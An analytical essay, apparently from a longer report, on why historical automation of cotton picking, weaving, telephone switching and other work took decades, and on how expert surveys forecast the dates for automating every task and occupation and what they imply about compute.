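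Cotton picking was hard to mechanize because the bolls on a plant ripen at different times and because a machine that strips them off also collects leaves. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a 1924 contest in Texas between a mule-drawn machine and an experienced field hand. After an hour the man was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner.

International Harvester began commercial production of a successful cotton picker in 1948. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, find that machines harvested 10% of the US crop by 1951 and 90% about 16 years later. The average western state reached 10% in 1951, but the average southeastern state did so only in 1960. The Southeast lagged partly because pickers worked badly on steep slopes. Western farms also got almost twice as much cotton per acre and could run a picker for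 four times as many hours each season, which made an expensive machine easier to pay for.

The cost of hand picking fell in most states after 1948 as machines reduced the demand for pickers, so rising wages don't explain the spread of the machines. Heinicke and Grove estimate that falling machine costs account for about two-fifths of the yearly increase in machine harvesting.

Before that, annual labour contracts may have delayed mechanization. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argues that they discouraged both invention and partial mechanization. A landlord who had to keep workers all year to have them at harvest saved little by mechanizing their spring work. Heinicke and Grove think southern institutions did little to slow adoption of the picker once factories were mass-producing it. The two claims are compatible, because Whatley's is mostly about inventing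 the machine and Heinicke and Grove's is mostly about adopting it.

People also changed the task to suit the machine. In 1946 Congress funded research to adapt the cotton plant and every stage of growing it, and engineers redesigned gins to handle damper, dirtier cotton. Planters dropped leaf-killing dust from aircraft before the harvest. Time's *Cotton Milestone* reports that in one early trial the machine still produced a poorer grade of cotton, but the savings in labour more than made up for it. The task machines finally took over was therefore easier than the one people had been doing. If employers can simplify other tasks in the same way, the difficulty of the original tasks overstates how capable machines have to be.

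### Weaving

Machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, according to *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016). The number of weaving jobs still increased, because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Since each yard needed only 2% of the original labour, output had to grow more than 50-fold for employment to rise.

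Weavers still replaced empty shuttles, tied broken threads and watched for flaws. Finding and tying one broken thread among hundreds takes good eyesight and nimble fingers, so some of this work probably remained because it was hard to mechanize. But late in the nineteenth century the Northrop loom began replacing empty bobbins automatically, which suggests that engineers of the period could have mechanized this job earlier.

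The 98% figure measures labour time, not the share of tasks that machines could do. If one weaver minds several looms, the labour needed per yard of cloth falls even if the weaver still does the same tasks. So both this figure and the number of jobs are poor measures of how much of weaving could technically be automated.

### Telephone switching

Telephone companies first employed operators to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long at a company that had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

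Technical difficulty explains much of the first 30 years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it didn't materially cut costs or improve service. By 1917 the equipment could match operators for speed and accuracy, and the company began recommending it for large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

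Reorganising the work was a large part of the remaining problem. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. AT&T had to replace handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and put letters on the dial so people could enter exchange names. Regulators had to approve new prices, although Feigenbaum and Gross note that regulation also gave AT&T a reason to invest in equipment. AT&T cited rising wages and a shortage of operators in its records, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no link between mechanization and local employment rates.

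Market size explains most of the final delay. An exchange with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching became very complicated in cities, so automation saved the most there and much less in small exchanges. The last operators AT&T replaced worked on Santa Catalina Island, off California. Connecting a call there was presumably simpler than in a large city, so in this case the easiest version of the task was among the last to be automated.

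### Elevator operators and the 1950 census

Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete.

The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Fox News, citing NPR, reports that Americans took about five more decades to become comfortable using one. This suggests that public trust was a bigger obstacle than engineering. The dates alone don't prove it, because coordinating several elevators in a busy building is a harder engineering problem than running one in a quiet building.

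Bessen's count shows how rarely automation eliminates a whole occupation, but it is weak evidence of how many tasks machines have taken over, because an occupation stays on the list even if machines do 98% of its work. The count also doesn't explain why the remaining tasks were left to people. It is still a useful warning to forecasters. In 2013, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, to be fully automatable with existing technology. Bessen found that none had been completely automated by 2016.

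### Hand and machine work in the same factory

The most detailed evidence comes from a US government study in the 1890s, which compared hand and machine production of more than 600 manufactured goods, step by step. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) found that even the most modern factories used steam or water power in only about half their operations. On average, an operation took 17% as much labour as it did in hand production. Power accounted for only a quarter to a third of the overall gain. Dividing the work among specialists and producing in large volumes also mattered.

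*"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes a type of shoe that took 72 tasks to make by hand and 173 in a factory, where 80 of the tasks used steam power. Workers sorted leather by eye because no machine of the time could do it. They also cut out parts with knives and scissors, although steam-powered presses could do this, so cutting must have been left to them for some other reason, such as cost.

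The factory also avoided carving wooden forms to fit each customer's feet, which took a shoemaker about 54 minutes. It bought forms in standard sizes instead and reused them for thousands of pairs.

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) rated how feasible it was to mechanize 626 kinds of work with late nineteenth-century technology in their working paper *Mechanization Takes Command*. Unlike adoption dates alone, such ratings can help separate technical difficulty from a factory owner's other reasons for leaving work to people.

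### Why the remaining tasks gain importance

In Davidson's growth model, the tasks left to people limit total output. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output *Y*ᵢ of each task into total output with the formula

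total output = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which they set below 1. If σ is 0.5, as in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, the formula becomes

total output = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …)

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and machines take over nine of them. The effect on total output depends on how much the machines produce and whether the displaced workers can move to the tenth task. If they all move, that task's output rises tenfold.

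| Output of each automated task | Total output if nobody moves | Total output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times as much | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 times | 53 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

Automating 90% of tasks may therefore only double output if the machines are not much more productive than the people they replace. Davidson's formula gives at least a tenfold increase because it assumes that workers can move and that automated work is abundant. In the row where the machines produce ten times as much, the tenth task's share of spending rises from 10% to 53% if no workers move, even though the task is no harder than before.

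Jones and Tonetti apply this model to US history. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved at their usual pace but never taken over new tasks. They project that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project explosive growth in output around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

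Those dates depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier.

We can't use the model to determine whether the remaining tasks were the hardest to mechanize. It assumes that businesses next automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti identify which tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call heroic.

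### Single-purpose machines and general systems

These historical machines did one job or a few closely related ones. After the cotton gin succeeded, inventors still had to solve the problem of picking cotton separately. A general AI system can use some of what it learned from one task on another, as the correlations between benchmark scores suggest. The 155 years between the gin and the commercial picker may therefore be a poor guide to how long such a system would take to go from an easy task to a hard one.

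What machines leave to people also depends on the kind of machine. *Taking technology to task* finds that the electrification of US factories in the early twentieth century reduced relative demand for jobs that needed dexterity and increased it for jobs that needed clerical, numerical, planning and people skills. Today's language models are much better at clerical work than at manual work. The tasks that electric motors left to people would therefore have been a poor guide to which tasks would be hard to automate with computers.

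A more general technology could also shorten the reorganisation. Strowger's switch could connect a call but couldn't write a bill or look up a number, so AT&T had to find other ways to do everything else an operator did. An AI that could do the whole job, including talking to callers, might have fitted into the old system with fewer changes. It would also be cheap to copy, which would make small markets less of an obstacle.

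Even so, organisations have to deploy a general system one task at a time. A hospital that buys an AI model must connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and change the work of the staff who rely on its output. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* draws this lesson from AT&T's switchboards. The need for this work is a good reason to expect delays, but weak evidence that the last tasks need much more compute.

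However, slow reorganisation can affect the compute gap by raising the compute a task requires. A more capable system that needs less reorganisation might meet Davidson's one-year limit when a weaker one would not.

### Years and orders of magnitude

History suggests that full automation could take decades after machines can do most of the work. Heinicke and Grove cite Arnulf Grübler's study of 265 innovations, in which the average time from 10% to 90% adoption was 41 years, compared with 16 years for the cotton picker. AI may spread faster because copying software is quicker than building machines, but connecting it to an organisation's other work could still take years.

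Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated mechanization. In 1947 International Harvester estimated a total market of 7,113 cotton pickers, but it had sold more than 24,000 by 1963. Around 1940, congressional hearings raised the prospect that telephone service would be completely mechanized within a few years, but that took until 1978.

These delays cannot be converted into OOMs, because more compute did not end them. At Korinek's rate of tenfold a year, the 59 years between AT&T's first dial telephones and its last local operators would equal 59 OOMs, even though automatic switches could already connect calls in 1919.

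## Which occupations experts expect to be automated last

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do people's jobs. It sent the first two to authors who had recently published at either of two machine-learning conferences, and the later two to authors from six leading conferences and journals. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

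Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls "high-level machine intelligence". They also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is called "full automation of labor". The table shows when the combined forecast for each reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
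|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The response rates are low, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team thinks the latest round underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

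### The order of tasks and jobs

AI Impacts asks researchers about four specific occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 they gave even odds that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, and expected AI researchers to be replaceable last. In 2022 and 2023, respondents again put surgeons and AI researchers well after the other two, although they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers sooner than the 2016 respondents had, and the other three occupations later.

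The 2023 survey also covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. This resembles Davidson's one-year condition but does not require the system to be profitable. Respondents expected AI to be able to do all but six of the tasks within ten years. Some of the latest dates were for mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists 22 years for proving theorems that a top journal would publish, 27 for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 17 for wiring a new house.

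Each person rated only four tasks, so this order comes from comparing the answers of different groups of about 250 people.

### Why every job comes so long after every task

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation of jobs should come no later than full automation of tasks. Respondents expect it 56 to 104 years later. The gap in years has shrunk since 2022, but respondents in the first survey, in 2016, put full automation of jobs 2.7 times as far away as full automation of tasks, and those in the latest put it about 4 times as far away. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 answers as full of contradictions, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes this one.

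Belief in a long tail of hard tasks does not by itself explain why experts expect all jobs to be automated later than all tasks. Whatever makes the last job hard to automate is itself a task, so it should delay both dates equally. The belief could produce the gap only if experts considered the tail when forecasting jobs but not when forecasting tasks.

The order of the questions makes that plausible. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents had to estimate dates for the four named occupations and think of another that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents asked about tasks did not go through these steps first. Perhaps people who considered only "every task" overlooked the hardest ones, in which case the later date is the better forecast. Or perhaps thinking of one hard-to-automate job made people overestimate how long the rest would take. AI Impacts also told people to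 assume that science would continue without major disruption when it asked about tasks, but not when it asked about jobs, so anyone worried about a war could have given a later date for jobs.

Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption. AI Impacts told them to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the estimate for full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can misread the question this way, some respondents probably did too.

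The instructions also told respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human, with jury service as the example. But the word "occupation" brings to mind priests and judges, jobs that Korinek and Suh think society may choose to reserve for humans. A respondent who included them might give a date centuries away without believing the work is hard for a machine.

A late date could therefore have several causes, and they have different consequences for compute:

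| Reason for putting a job last | Should respondents count it? | Does it widen the compute gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The work is difficult for AI | Yes | Yes, if more compute would help |
| AI has too few examples to learn from | Yes | Only if compute can make up for missing data |
| The worker has to be physically present | Yes, including the cost of a robot | Only through perception and control |
| Someone must be liable for mistakes | No | No |
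| Customers prefer a person | No | No |

AI Impacts could separate some of these by asking the same people both questions in random order, then asking anyone who gave different dates why.

### How wording moves the dates

AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so the change in wording doubled the forecast time.

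The answers about jobs also look rough. In 2016, the median answers from respondents who gave years for set probabilities were 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Such round numbers suggest that many people meant "a very long time" rather than a particular date.

Analysing the answers adds further uncertainty because, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgment. When AI Impacts chose the years and asked for probabilities, it usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a 50% date 93 years away depends heavily on how the curve is extended past 50 years.

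For example, suppose one person gives full automation a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma distribution, the kind of curve AI Impacts uses, then reaches 50% after about 150 years. Another person gives 1%, 4% and 20% for the same periods. Their curve rises more steeply at the end and reaches 50% after about 100 years. The second person's 50% date is about 50 years earlier, even though they are more doubtful about the next two decades and gave the same answer for 50 years ahead.

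### The Forecasting Research Institute and a survey of economists

The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a panel of AI experts over time. Its 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which excludes the latest answers and makes the median earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast.

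Even so, 2050 is 48 years before AI Impacts' latest date for all occupations. Physical work may account for some of the difference, but the two surveys also asked different people different questions and used different definitions, so we can't treat the 48 years as the extra time experts expect robots to need.

The panel's members disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Participants also wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, so the panel is more useful than a list of dates for learning why people expect fast or slow progress.

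Economists and other forecasters seem to distinguish what AI can do from how much it will change the economy. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 expert forecasters and 401 members of the public. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, only AI industry insiders expect economic growth above 4% a year. Karger's team asked about growth, not particular jobs, but the answers make it more plausible that AI Impacts' respondents were assuming slow adoption when they gave late dates for full automation.

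### Forecasts that have come due

The clearest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. In 2023, respondents thought AI had an even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by about 2050. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

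If the chance of success were the same every year, the 2023 forecast would imply about a 7% chance within three years, and the panel's forecast about 6% within one. Events that unlikely do happen, and both groups failed to expect the same single event, so this doesn't prove their forecasts are bad in general.

The order in which AI Impacts' respondents expected tasks to be automated is harder to defend. They expected AI to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems. By late 2026 AI had settled several well-known conjectures, while people still did comparable manual work such as plumbing. Erdil had predicted in 2024 that mathematics would come before such manual work. The respondents may have judged how hard a task would be for AI by how hard it is for people.

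They may have made the same mistake about their own profession, but the evidence is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. The same paper reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated the model had made them about four times as productive, though this is probably too high. These figures show AI doing a growing share of research, but not that it can replace a researcher. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not write an acceptable paper by themselves.

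Researchers' forecasts haven't all been too cautious. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in 2016, respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15. This comparison is hard to interpret because AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI might already have done them. Other forecasts look about right. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. AI has probably reached both milestones on time, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering for two research projects in 2026.

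This record gives little reason to trust a detailed ranking of jobs. Experts seem able to tell that some work is much closer to automation than the rest, particularly when it resembles what AI already does. They have been worse at comparing intellectual work with manual work, and the long-tail argument depends on such comparisons. Nobody can yet check the predicted order for truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, because machines cannot fully replace any of them.

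### Turning dates into compute

Forecast dates, like the delays in past mechanization, can't be converted directly into OOMs of compute. Over the 56 years between the latest dates for all tasks and all jobs, effective compute would grow by about 8 OOMs if it doubled every two years, and by 56 if it grew tenfold a year. Two respondents could therefore give the same dates but disagree by 48 OOMs about the compute required.

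The surveys also lack a starting point for the gap. AI Impacts did not weight its tasks by wages or ask when AI would be able to do 20% of paid cognitive work. The probabilities can't supply that date, because respondents who give a 10% chance of full automation by 2037 are not predicting that machines will be able to do 10% of jobs by then.

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experts and expert forecasters surveyed in August 2025 gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Their forecast helps predict how fast developers will cross a compute gap, but not how wide the gap is.

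Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a more relevant question, whether greater scale would be enough to reach AGI. About 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said that current methods are enough, and 26% said that they might be. The poll is small, and it defined AGI loosely enough that 22% thought it already existed. Still, if half of researchers think current methods are inadequate, the late dates they give for automating the last jobs are poor evidence that those jobs need vastly more compute.

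To estimate the gap, researchers would have to ask experts how much effective training compute AI would need to do each job, and whether that much would be enough with today's data and methods. An expert who thought no amount of compute would be enough could still rank the job last.
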